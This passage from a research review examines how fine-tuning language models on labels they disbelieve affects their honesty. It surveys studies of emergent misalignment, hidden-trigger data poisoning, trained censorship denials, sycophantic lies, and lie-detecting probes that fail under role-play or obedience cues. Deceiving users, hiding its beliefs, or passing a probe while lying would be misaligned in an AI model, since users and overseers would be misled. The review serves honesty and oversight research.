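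The fall from 99% to 72% after training on the answers alone is the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning can reduce honesty. But the false answers in that training were ones the model knew to be wrong, not correct answers it disbelieved. Each question also appeared once with a true answer and once with a false one, so the model may have become less certain which was right, in which case some of the bad verdicts were honest mistakes.

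### Errors in the exam's answer key

The comparison assumes that the exam's answers are correct, but many may not be. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and several models check all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. A revision does not necessarily mean that the answer was wrong, because many questions were ambiguous or left out necessary information. Narrower checks give lower figures. One review found that published research conflicted with 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions, and the exam's organisers later found that experts disagreed with about 18% in a similar subset.

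These errors probably affect the selected questions more than the rest of the exam. Question writers had to show that leading models got their questions wrong, and a question with a wrong answer in the key easily meets that requirement if the models answer correctly. Zhai and colleagues also found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or its reference answer. Correcting these errors raised the accuracy of eight leading models on the affected questions by 30 to 40 percentage points. Selecting questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently disagrees with the key is therefore quite a good way to find mistakes in the key.

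Suppose, for illustration, that the answer key is wrong on 15% of the questions, and that GPT-4.1 consistently gives the right answer to 30% of those and the same wrong answer to 20% of the others. The selection would then include 4.5% of the exam because the key is wrong and 17% because the model is wrong. The model would be right on 4.5 / 21.5, or about 21%, of the selected questions.

Errors on this scale could not explain why training on the belief-matched verdicts succeeded. About 79% of those verdicts were false according to the answer key, so the training should have failed if honesty spread only when verdicts were true. Truth could explain the result only if most of the key were wrong.

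Errors in the answer key cast more doubt on the failure of the truth-matched verdicts. Where the key is wrong, a verdict meant to match the truth is both false and disbelieved. Reversing only 10% of the verdicts weakened the transfer in the easy dataset, so errors in a fifth of them could weaken it considerably. The experiment is therefore better evidence that honest verdicts spread honesty, even when they are false, than that correct but disbelieved verdicts prevent it. Repeating it with the 668 confirmed questions would be a clear improvement, if enough of them met the selection rule.

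### Invented mistakes and real ones

Self-report fine-tuning makes a model less reliable on simple facts, because half of its training answers are false. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by having GPT-4.1 admit to its own mistakes instead of invented ones. They asked the model questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ten times each and kept those it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time. They used the same questions and conversation format in two training sets, one with wrong options the model had never chosen and the other with wrong answers it had given.

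Training on real mistakes did protect the model's accuracy. The test used SimpleQA questions that the untrained model can answer correctly:

| Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on invented mistakes | 48% |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 11% |
| Untrained | 9% |

The model trained with the original recipe did about as badly, getting 43% wrong. The untrained model's 9% error rate is a little odd, since the questions were chosen because it gets them right, and the follow-up's introduction gives its error rate as "essentially 0%". Whichever figure is right, training the model on its own mistakes seems to have done little damage.

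However, honesty learned from invented mistakes generalized much further. Chaurasia and colleagues gave each model a correct or incorrect answer as if it were the model's own, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. They scored each model by how much more often it confessed to a mistake after a wrong answer than after a correct one. The model trained on invented mistakes scored 48 percentage points, compared with 5 for the model trained on its own mistakes, which did about as well as the untrained model. The gap was wider on two of the hidden-objective tasks, where training on invented mistakes brought F1 close to its maximum.

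The results without the instruction to conceal are more relevant to learned dishonesty. With no instruction, the untrained model confessed reliably, so the score could have fallen after training. Training on the model's own mistakes did not noticeably lower it. When told only to defend its answer, the untrained model no longer confessed reliably, but both trained models did. Training on correct verdicts against its own answers therefore made the model slightly more honest in a task similar to the training, and no less honest in less similar tasks.

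This is mildly reassuring about correct labels that contradict a model, but it doesn't quite test labels the model disbelieves. GPT-4.1 answered most of these questions correctly at least about half the time, so many of its mistakes were guesses. A verdict that a guess was wrong is closer to a label the model doesn't know to be true or false than to one it disbelieves.

### How firmly the model held its mistakes

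Chaurasia and colleagues first suspected that the model believed its own mistakes, and that training it to admit them therefore did not teach it to admit to anything it recognised as false. To test this, they made two more training sets, matched for difficulty. They measured the model's belief in a mistake as the share of its sampled answers that contained that mistake. Mean belief was 0.13 in one set and 0.65 in the other.

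If belief were what mattered, training on the weakly held mistakes should have transferred better. But both sets produced almost the same F1 on the hidden-objective tasks, far below that of the invented mistakes. The test was small and used only one kind of evaluation. The 0.65 is also puzzling, because no wrong answer can have a share above 0.60 on a question that the model gets right at least 40% of the time. Either these questions met a different standard or the measure of belief differs in some way.

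Another possibility was that the model had learned a narrow habit of rejecting whatever it would normally say. Chaurasia and colleagues showed the trained models wrong answers to new questions. Both rejected 89% of the answers that GPT-4.1 would never give. The model trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of the kind GPT-4.1 does give, compared with 27% for the model trained on invented mistakes, even though honesty generalised less in the former. It may have become better at recognising its own errors, or simply more doubtful about its own answers. Testing whether it also rejects its own correct answers would help distinguish these explanations.

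### Where the two studies disagree

On-policy data is training text that the model itself would produce, and off-policy data comes from elsewhere. The studies seem to contradict each other about the two, mostly because they apply the terms differently. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty spreads when a model admits on-policy mistakes, while Chaurasia and colleagues find that off-policy mistakes work better. But Li and colleagues count a false answer as on-policy if training or a prompt has led the model to produce it, whereas Chaurasia and colleagues count it only if the model gave it before any training.

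| Training data | Li and colleagues | Chaurasia and colleagues | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented mistakes that the model learns to give and admit | On-policy | Off-policy | Strong |
| Invented mistakes placed in the conversation, with training on the verdicts only | Off-policy | Not tested | Little |
| The model's own mistakes, which it learns to admit | Not tested on their own | On-policy | Weak |

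The original recipe is thus on-policy under one definition and off-policy under the other, and both teams find that it works.

Their real disagreement is about belief. The exam experiment suggests that verdicts spread honesty when they match what the model believes. If so, admitting a mistake with a belief of 0.13, which the model mostly rejects, should be fairly honest and work nearly as well as admitting an invented mistake, but it did not. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate belief from the source of the answer, because an answer the model never gives has a belief of zero by construction.

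One way to reconcile the studies is to compare the loss on the answer that precedes the verdict. An answer with a probability of 0.65 has a loss of 0.6 bits, and one with a probability of 0.13 has a loss of 2.9 bits. An invented answer that the model would give once in a thousand attempts has a loss of 10 bits. Training on either set of real mistakes therefore teaches the model little that it wasn't already doing, while training on invented ones teaches it to state things it thinks are false. The error rates of 11% and 48% fit this explanation. Perhaps honesty generalizes when a model learns to say something it disbelieves and then admit that it did so.

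That would also explain the exam results. Both versions teach the model to give the key's answer, which it disbelieves, but the belief-matched version then trains it to admit this, while the truth-matched version trains it to insist that the answer was true. Chaurasia and colleagues similarly hypothesize that reporting consistent with the model's beliefs is what spreads. They could not look inside GPT-4.1 to check this, and they tested only that model, mostly with one random seed. If the explanation is right, the loss of accuracy will be hard to avoid, because the false statements that cause it are also the ones the model is trained to admit.

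## Training models on answers they know to be false

If contradicting a model's belief were enough to teach it dishonesty, the effect should be strongest for labels the model knows to be false. A false label usually lacks the support that other facts give a correct one, so a model that learns to give it is more likely to still disbelieve it. Researchers have trained models on false labels many times, and the results range from almost no change in honesty to broad misbehaviour.

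### Wrong guesses about bloggers

In a 2026 experiment, researchers gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked it to work out each author's gender, cite its evidence and commit to an answer. The model was right about 284 authors and wrong about 116. The researchers trained some copies of the model on its right answers and others on its wrong ones. In another comparison, they used only the 284 right answers and made a false version of each by changing the final word, so an argument that the author was female ended in "male".

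They then tested the trained models on unrelated tasks, including MASK and 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor. Training on true labels and training on false labels had nearly identical effects. On the censorship questions, four of the trained models repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether their labels were true or false. The comparison gave the same result with Gemma 3 27B.

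However, a model that wrongly calls a blogger male may well believe it. To find answers the model was more likely to know were false, the researchers sampled sixteen answers per post and kept false ones that a judge found persuasive. They also trained a probe to read the blogger's gender from the model's activations before it began to reason. The model stated the wrong gender in all 34 answers they kept, but the probe identified the right one 74% of the time. Training on this subset was the only version that made the model repeat the government's framing more often. The effect was weak, and MASK scores did not change.

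Even this subset is a poor test of known falsehoods. It has only 34 examples, and the probe also gave the false answer on nine of them. Where the probe was right, it showed that the activations contained information about the author's gender, but the model may not have used that information to form a belief. The model had also produced each false answer itself within sixteen attempts, so it can't have assigned any of them a very low probability.

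### Emergent misalignment

Training on other false or harmful data has had much larger effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in answer to factual questions. Its accuracy was only 47% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

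Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on the same insecure code also seemed to have no such effect when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when they worded the test questions like the classroom requests.

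*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became more misaligned after training on incorrect advice than after training on insecure code. Unlike insecure code, incorrect advice usually contains false statements.

Harmless wrong answers are the closest match to labels that a model merely disbelieves. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate copy of the model on each level. In one trivia example, the mildest answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the most extreme has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

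The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest wrong mathematics answers, and to over 60% after training on the most extreme ones. In every domain, misalignment was higher when the untrained model had assigned lower probability to the wrong answers. The trained models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still favoured the right option in multiple-choice ones.

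The five levels differ in how easily an answer could pass for an honest error, as well as in disbelief. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the sea is harder to believe than one that puts it in Madrid, and it looks less like an honest error. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the false claim stayed the same. For each of 12 well-known facts, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, the model wrote two sets of answers based on the opposite claim. For one set, the researchers told it to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They deleted all the instructions before training.

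The answers written under instructions to be wrong caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on those answers, misalignment also rose with how strongly a probe still favoured the true fact after training. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, with Pluto as an outlier. This is the best evidence so far that training on false labels does more harm when the model still believes the true fact.

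### Dishonesty under pressure

Misaligned answers include praise for dictators as well as lies, so these scores do not measure honesty. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They trained small open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and compared each with a model trained on correct data of the same kind.

On the factual part of MASK, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34 after training on wrong mathematics. With correct and wrong medical advice, it scored 55 and 38. On the disinformation part, it scored 71 after training on secure code and 37 after insecure code, but it scored higher after wrong mathematics than after correct mathematics.

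Hu and colleagues also mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. They tested the resulting models on DeceptionBench, which looks for final answers that contradict the model's own reasoning and beliefs. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers:

| Bad advice, relative to ordinary data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 2% | Not reported | 22.8 |
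| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | Not reported |
| 50% | 26.7 | Not reported |

Qwen's rate rises steadily, while Llama's has no clear pattern. The percentages imply only about 180 scored answers per model, so a difference of less than roughly 9 points could plausibly be due to chance. No mixture differs that much from ordinary data alone. Training only on severely wrong medical advice makes a larger difference, with a rate of 34% compared with 22% for correct advice. Honesty scores on MASK fell with less bad data. After training with 1% bad advice added, Qwen's score was about a quarter lower than the original model's, and Llama's was 8% lower.

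The mathematics result matters most here because its labels are false and probably disbelieved but do little harm. It suggests that training on such labels can make a model misstate its beliefs about other subjects when it has an incentive to. Dishonesty can also spread without such an incentive. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used a version of Qwen3-14B trained on confidently wrong trivia answers. They say it gives false, made-up or absurd answers to direct questions in general, at least under certain system prompts.

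### Who would write such answers

Training on labels that contradict a model's beliefs can leave the model honest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites, as an unexpected side effect of training, a model that adopted a nineteenth-century persona after learning outdated bird names. These names conflict with the modern ones the model would normally give. If it had only memorised the old names or learned to contradict itself, that would not explain the persona. The persona makes sense if the model learned what kind of person would use such names, in this case an honest person from another time.

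Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 was harmless by itself, and all used an unusual format. When a question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to a standard set of test questions were misaligned.

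Both results fit the thesis that training strengthens whatever motive the model attributes to the writer. They also suggest why the blog experiment had so little effect. A well-argued but wrong guess about a blogger's gender looks like an honest mistake, whereas hiding flaws in a customer's code or insisting that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico does not.

### Why the results differ

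Harmful training answers probably make emergent misalignment worse, but it can occur without them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found misalignment after training on wrong cooking times and wrong sports rules. Two content filters flagged at most about 2% of their false answers about well-known facts, but flagged most of the bad medical and financial advice used as a comparison.

Making errors more obvious has no consistent effect on misalignment. When the wrong answers were harmless, more extreme errors caused more misalignment. With bad advice, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. On DeceptionBench, severe errors were worse than subtle ones in mathematics and medicine, but subtle errors were worse in code. This could be partly because different errors suggest different things about the writer. A small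 arithmetic slip looks innocent, whereas dangerous medical advice full of technical detail looks like the work of someone competent who wants to mislead.

Framing had a clear effect in several experiments. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful answers into a model's prompt either as examples of its own behaviour or as evidence about someone else's. Presenting them as the model's own raised misalignment by 30 points for financial advice and 32 for sports. However, that experiment involved no training, and framing had no consistent effect in the blog experiment, where the researchers also tried casting the model as a deceiver who privately knew the truth.

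Framing might also explain the experiment on 12 well-known facts without any role for disbelief. Ye and colleagues discuss subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits of the model that wrote its training data, even though the text never mentions them. The more harmful answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, and traces of those instructions may have remained after the instructions themselves were deleted. A simple classifier that counted words could tell the two sets of answers apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not seen, so any shared trace is not obvious from word choice. The possibility matters for correct labels because an expert who writes "Canberra" in good faith would leave no traces of lying.

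Model size may explain part of the difference. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 models and found that larger ones were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 for training on code and 0.90 for medical advice. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed it consistently, unlike those below 70 billion. The blog experiment used a 32-billion-parameter model. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found clear effects in a 27-billion-parameter model, and Hu and colleagues found changes in honesty at 7 and 8 billion.

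A more promising explanation seems to be how improbable the training answers are for the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 22% when another model had. In tests with two other models, misalignment increased with the loss on the training answers. The blog experiment used answers that its model had given without being told to be wrong, so their loss was probably low. In self-report fine-tuning, invented mistakes similarly had a much larger effect than the model's own.

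It is also unclear how far these models have become dishonest in the way a person might be. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked narrowly fine-tuned models 175 questions, chosen so that ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain contradictory answers. The models often contradicted themselves, and some were confused about their own identity. Some apparent lies may therefore come from models that no longer have a stable view. This would also make MASK scores harder to interpret, despite the benchmark's consistency checks.

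### Denials in released models

Chinese companies have run something like this experiment on a large scale by training their open-weight models to refuse, deflect or deny when users ask about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. The same models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have learned the facts.

The 90-question test that the blog experiment borrowed comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects. The researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, limiting how many came from each subject, and set ten aside for tuning their methods. They collected more than 1,500 facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and counted how many each censored model stated or contradicted.

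Several methods recovered the facts without teaching them to the model. One dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question. Another filled the prompt with 16 of the model's own truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, unrelated to censored subjects, worked best on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raising the share of facts it revealed over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. No method removed the false answers completely.

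Ordinary chat data made the answers more truthful too, which may be why both true and false labels reduced the government's framing in the blog experiment. This effect also suggests that the trained denials are fairly shallow.

Casademunt and colleagues did not test whether the denials spread to other subjects, but some of their results suggest that they mostly do not. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, it identified the false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. A model that had learned a general rule of defending official answers should have defended them here too. Probes trained on data unrelated to censored subjects also detected many of the falsehoods. In each pair of the probes' training examples, the same answer followed a request for accurate information and a request for false information.

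When the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter model whether its last answer had been inaccurate, however, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The training may have damaged its honesty more widely, or the question may just have been difficult for a small model. Comparing it with the same model before censorship training would help settle this, but the study did not include that comparison.

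Evidence from censored models shows that a model can learn to keep denying a fact in conversation without losing it. However, these denials have a recognisable political context, so the model can easily limit them to certain subjects. A disbelieved label that corrects the model about the capital of Australia has no such context. The model might treat it as an isolated exception or as an example of how to answer factual questions in general.

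### What carries over to correct labels

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish a true update from a false one when both contradict its knowledge. That is right about the loss, and it gives a reason to expect correct labels that a model disbelieves to have some of the same effects as false labels. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital has no direct way to determine that the label "Canberra" is a correction and not a mistake.

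But to a model that disbelieves it, "Canberra" is at worst a plausible mistake, closer to placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid than in the sea, and the mildest mathematics errors led to only 4% misaligned answers. Every label in that training set was also a model's deliberate attempt at a wrong answer. In an ordinary fine-tuning set, most labels match the model's beliefs, which suggests an honest author.

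Mixing disbelieved labels with many others may leave a problem that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 9% of its answers were misaligned. By analogy, a model that learns to give an answer key's replies even when it disbelieves them might do so only in exam-like settings, and a general honesty test would not reveal it.

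Training on accurate answers can also have harmful side effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on factually defensible answers about economics that leaned left or right. The model's views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Ye and colleagues mention a case from commercial training in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. These examples show that a model can learn unintended things from acceptable-looking answers, but they don't show that contradicting the model's beliefs caused the changes.

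The experiment on well-known facts could be extended to test labels that are correct but that the model disbelieves. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and dropped those for which the untrained model did not favour the truth. All the dropped facts concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so the model may have had no view on some of them and a mistaken view on others. Researchers could take the events for which it consistently expected the wrong outcome, train it on the true outcomes, and repeat the same misalignment tests to see whether correct labels cause any of the misalignment that false ones do.

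## What internal activations show after fine-tuning

Suppose training has taught the Sydney model to say "Canberra" in every conversation about Australia. Researchers cannot tell from its answers alone whether it has revised its belief or is predicting the answer key, so they also look at the activations that lead to those answers.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The researcher runs each one through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones. The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight:

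score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A positive score means that the statement's activations look more like those of true statements than false ones. Real layers have thousands of activations, but this example uses two, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" produces the activations (1.5, 0.5), its score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" produces (0.5, 1), its score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The model therefore represents the Sydney statement much as it represents true ones. The statements used to train the probe must leave out Australia, or the probe could learn the right answer from them.

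Researchers then test the probe on new statements, usually by measuring its AUC. If three true statements score 2, 1 and −0.5, and three false ones score 0, −1 and −2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5.

To compare a model before and after training, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues calculate a margin:

margin = (mean score of true versions − mean score of false versions) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

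If that standard deviation is 1.25, the Sydney model starts with a margin of (−1 − 1.5) / 1.25 = −2. The three things it could learn from the label "Canberra" should then leave different patterns:

| | Revised belief | Isolated answer | Changed reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the trained question | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Margin for the capital | Positive | May rise, mainly in the trained wording | Still negative |
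| Margin for related facts, such as the seat of parliament | Positive | Still negative | Still negative |
| Answers to untrained questions that the model gets wrong | Mostly unchanged | Unchanged | Move towards the key where the model can predict it |

The margin for the capital is not enough by itself. In the experiments on small Llama models, for instance, the score of a false claim about baking rose a great deal, while the scores of related statements hardly changed.

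The margin can differ between models that say the same thing. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment on well-known facts, all the models came to assert the false versions. When the training answers came from a coherent story, the true version's margin over the false one fell below zero for most facts, which suggests that the model had come to believe the false version. The margin fell less when the answers came from a model instructed to be wrong.

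### When a model stops admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning can change what a model reports while leaving the relevant information in its activations. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. This made the model much more likely to make up an answer to a question it should have declined. But probes on its activations could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, with a high AUC at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment.

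It took little training to restore the admissions of ignorance. Honesty recovered sharply after 60 gradient steps on data that included "I don't know" answers. Shi and colleagues also found a repair that needed no further training. They looked for neurons that mattered for honesty but not for HotpotQA, reset them to their values before fine-tuning, and corrected them slightly to fit the rest of the network. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of how well the model identifies unanswerable questions:

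| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on HotpotQA | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0 |
| Random neurons reset | 54.2 |
| Selected neurons reset | 66.0 |
| Selected neurons reset and corrected | 72.8 |
| Retrained on 5,000 examples | 70.6 |

The full repair used 256 examples and lowered HotpotQA accuracy only slightly, from 30.7% to 30.3%. It also worked on other Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. If fine-tuning had destroyed the model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions, resetting a fifth of its parameters would probably not have brought it back.

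However, the probes are weaker evidence than they seem. They were trained on unanswerable questions with false premises, which may be recognizable from their odd wording alone. Activations can contain information about that wording without the model treating it as a reason to doubt itself, just as they contained the right gender in 74% of the false answers about bloggers. The study also did not sort the HotpotQA labels by what the model believed. It shows that fine-tuning can suppress admissions of ignorance, but not that it can teach a model to contradict its beliefs.

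### Models trained to err on a cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe could recover the right answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on twelve tasks. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's labels for addition problems marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

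Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained the probe on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75% of the difference. Its AUC was then 0.79, between 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for the truth.

Probes of the middle layers usually matched the truth, but probes of later layers sometimes matched what the model was about to say. A researcher who looked only at the later layers could wrongly conclude that the model had come to believe Bob's answers.

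In one task, Bob makes the Sydney mistake of taking the most populous city in a region to be its capital, but the models hardly learned this error. The AUC for the truth was 0.89 in Bob's contexts, close to the 0.93 in Alice's, so there was almost nothing for a probe to recover.

These models show that a model can give a false answer while still representing the truth internally. But their training also rewarded correct answers for Alice, which favored keeping track of the truth. An ordinary fine-tuning set has no second character for whom the model's old answer is still right, so the old belief may be lost more easily.

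### Traces that training leaves behind

A probe that distinguishes an honest model from a dishonest one may be detecting the training itself. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, May 2026) compares two versions of each of five models with between 1.4 and 9 billion parameters, one fine-tuned on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two versions' activations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 for four models and 0.9997 for the fifth. Before fine-tuning, the best AUC for distinguishing correct from incorrect examples was between 0.72 and 0.84.

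Two checks greatly weaken this result. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so the probes depended heavily on the original phrasing. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell those apart with an AUC of at least 0.99. The direction in activation space that separated these control models had little overlap with the one that separated honest from dishonest models, but removing the control direction still made the honesty probes less confident. Steering the models along the honesty direction mostly produced repetitive nonsense. Zolfaghari does not conclude that the dishonest models still knew the right answers, and the experiment would not support that conclusion.

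Fine-tuning may also change a model's representations so much that a probe trained beforehand no longer works. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) refits its measuring tool on each fine-tuned model, and one of its main results holds with or without refitting. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that truth probes transferred between the pre-trained, fine-tuned and final versions of Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of accuracy. But that comparison covers general facts, and the results might differ for facts that training directly contradicted.

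### Belief and the retraction of errors

If probes measure something like belief, their scores should predict what a model does. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested this on wrong answers that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had the knowledge to reject. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked about it separately. Yang and Jia put the wrong answer back in the conversation and let the model continue. The models retracted only 1.5% to 25% of their errors, depending on the model and the kind of question.

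Probes trained on other question sets scored answers high when models stood by them and low when models retracted them, whether or not the answers were correct. So a model could represent Clinton as a right answer immediately after giving it, even though it knew enough to see that the answer was wrong.

Yang and Jia then intervened on the activations. They took the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, v, and added a multiple of it at the last token of the model's answer:

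h′ = h + αv

The models retracted more than 70% of their answers when steered towards disbelief (negative α) and almost none when steered towards belief (positive α). The effect depended little on whether the answers were correct, since only about half of Llama's retractions under negative steering were of wrong answers.

Llama left some errors unretracted because it usually ended its reply straight after the answer. Adding the word "is" raised the share of errors it retracted from 26% to 57% on one set of questions but made no difference on the other. Steering still had a strong effect with the extra word in place, so stopping early cannot explain all the failures to retract.

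In the final experiment, which is the most relevant to labels, Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", whichever was true. On new questions of the same kind, it retracted 85% of its errors in one set, up from 25%, and 90% in the other, up from 15%. The probe scores of wrong answers also fell, mostly in line with the new verdicts. The correct labels seem to have changed how the model represented its answers as well as what it said about them.

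These labels contradicted the probe's reading at that moment but matched what the model said when asked separately, so the model did not disbelieve them in the usual sense. It already had the facts it needed to accept them. GPT-4.1 lacked such facts when Li and colleagues trained it on verdicts about exam questions that it consistently got wrong. The probe scores could also have fallen because the probe reads the activations just before the verdict begins, when they may already reflect that the model is about to write "is not".

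### What a probe may be tracking instead

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be belief. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives the example of how many people believe a claim, which often correlates with truth. Many people think Sydney is Australia's capital, so in a study of the Sydney model, a probe that tracked common opinion would favour Sydney both before and after training. The model would then seem to be hiding a belief it had given up. A probe that tracked likelihood could make the opposite error, switching to Canberra because fine-tuning makes that answer more probable, even if the model still believed Sydney was the capital and only its reporting rule had changed.

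*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* raises the problem of likelihood, but it also gives partial evidence that the truth probe was not just tracking what people endorse. A probe for what people of a past era believed had a direction nearly at right angles to the truth probe's.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran harder tests on eight earlier probes. They had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. One probe's AUC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it mostly ranked false answers above true ones. In another test, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and only the wrong answer followed that instruction. On this test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance.

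Obedience is a particular concern after fine-tuning because training makes the label the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth would indicate a changed belief whenever the model had learned its labels, whether or not its belief had changed.

Von Klinski and colleagues address their own objection by training a better probe. Its training data include prompts telling the model to answer incorrectly, so truth no longer correlates with obedience or likelihood. On Llama, the probe reached an AUC of 0.976 in the role-play test and 1.000 in the obedience test. Other confounds probably remain, though. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes scored nearly perfectly on all three tests for known confounds but 0.17 under role-play.

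Another limitation of the new probe is that von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the model's default assistant persona answered incorrectly, so belief and truth always coincided in their data. Their results therefore cannot show whether the probe would track belief or truth when a model is sincerely wrong. Earlier work suggests that the answer is mixed, since the probes in Tan and colleagues' study still detected many errors that models made consistently.

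Probes may also fail on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's. This is the kind of lie that most resembles predicting an answer key. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. The probes worked well across all five, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every kind of data together did well on all of them, so they argue that a general signal exists and that probes trained on narrower data miss it.

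Post-training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with factual probes. When Ying and colleagues applied such probes to these lies, the AUC was 0.74 in the pre-trained version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. However, some of the answers may not have been lies, because the users claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, which may have persuaded the model. In that case it would be correct for the probe to classify the model's new answer as sincere.

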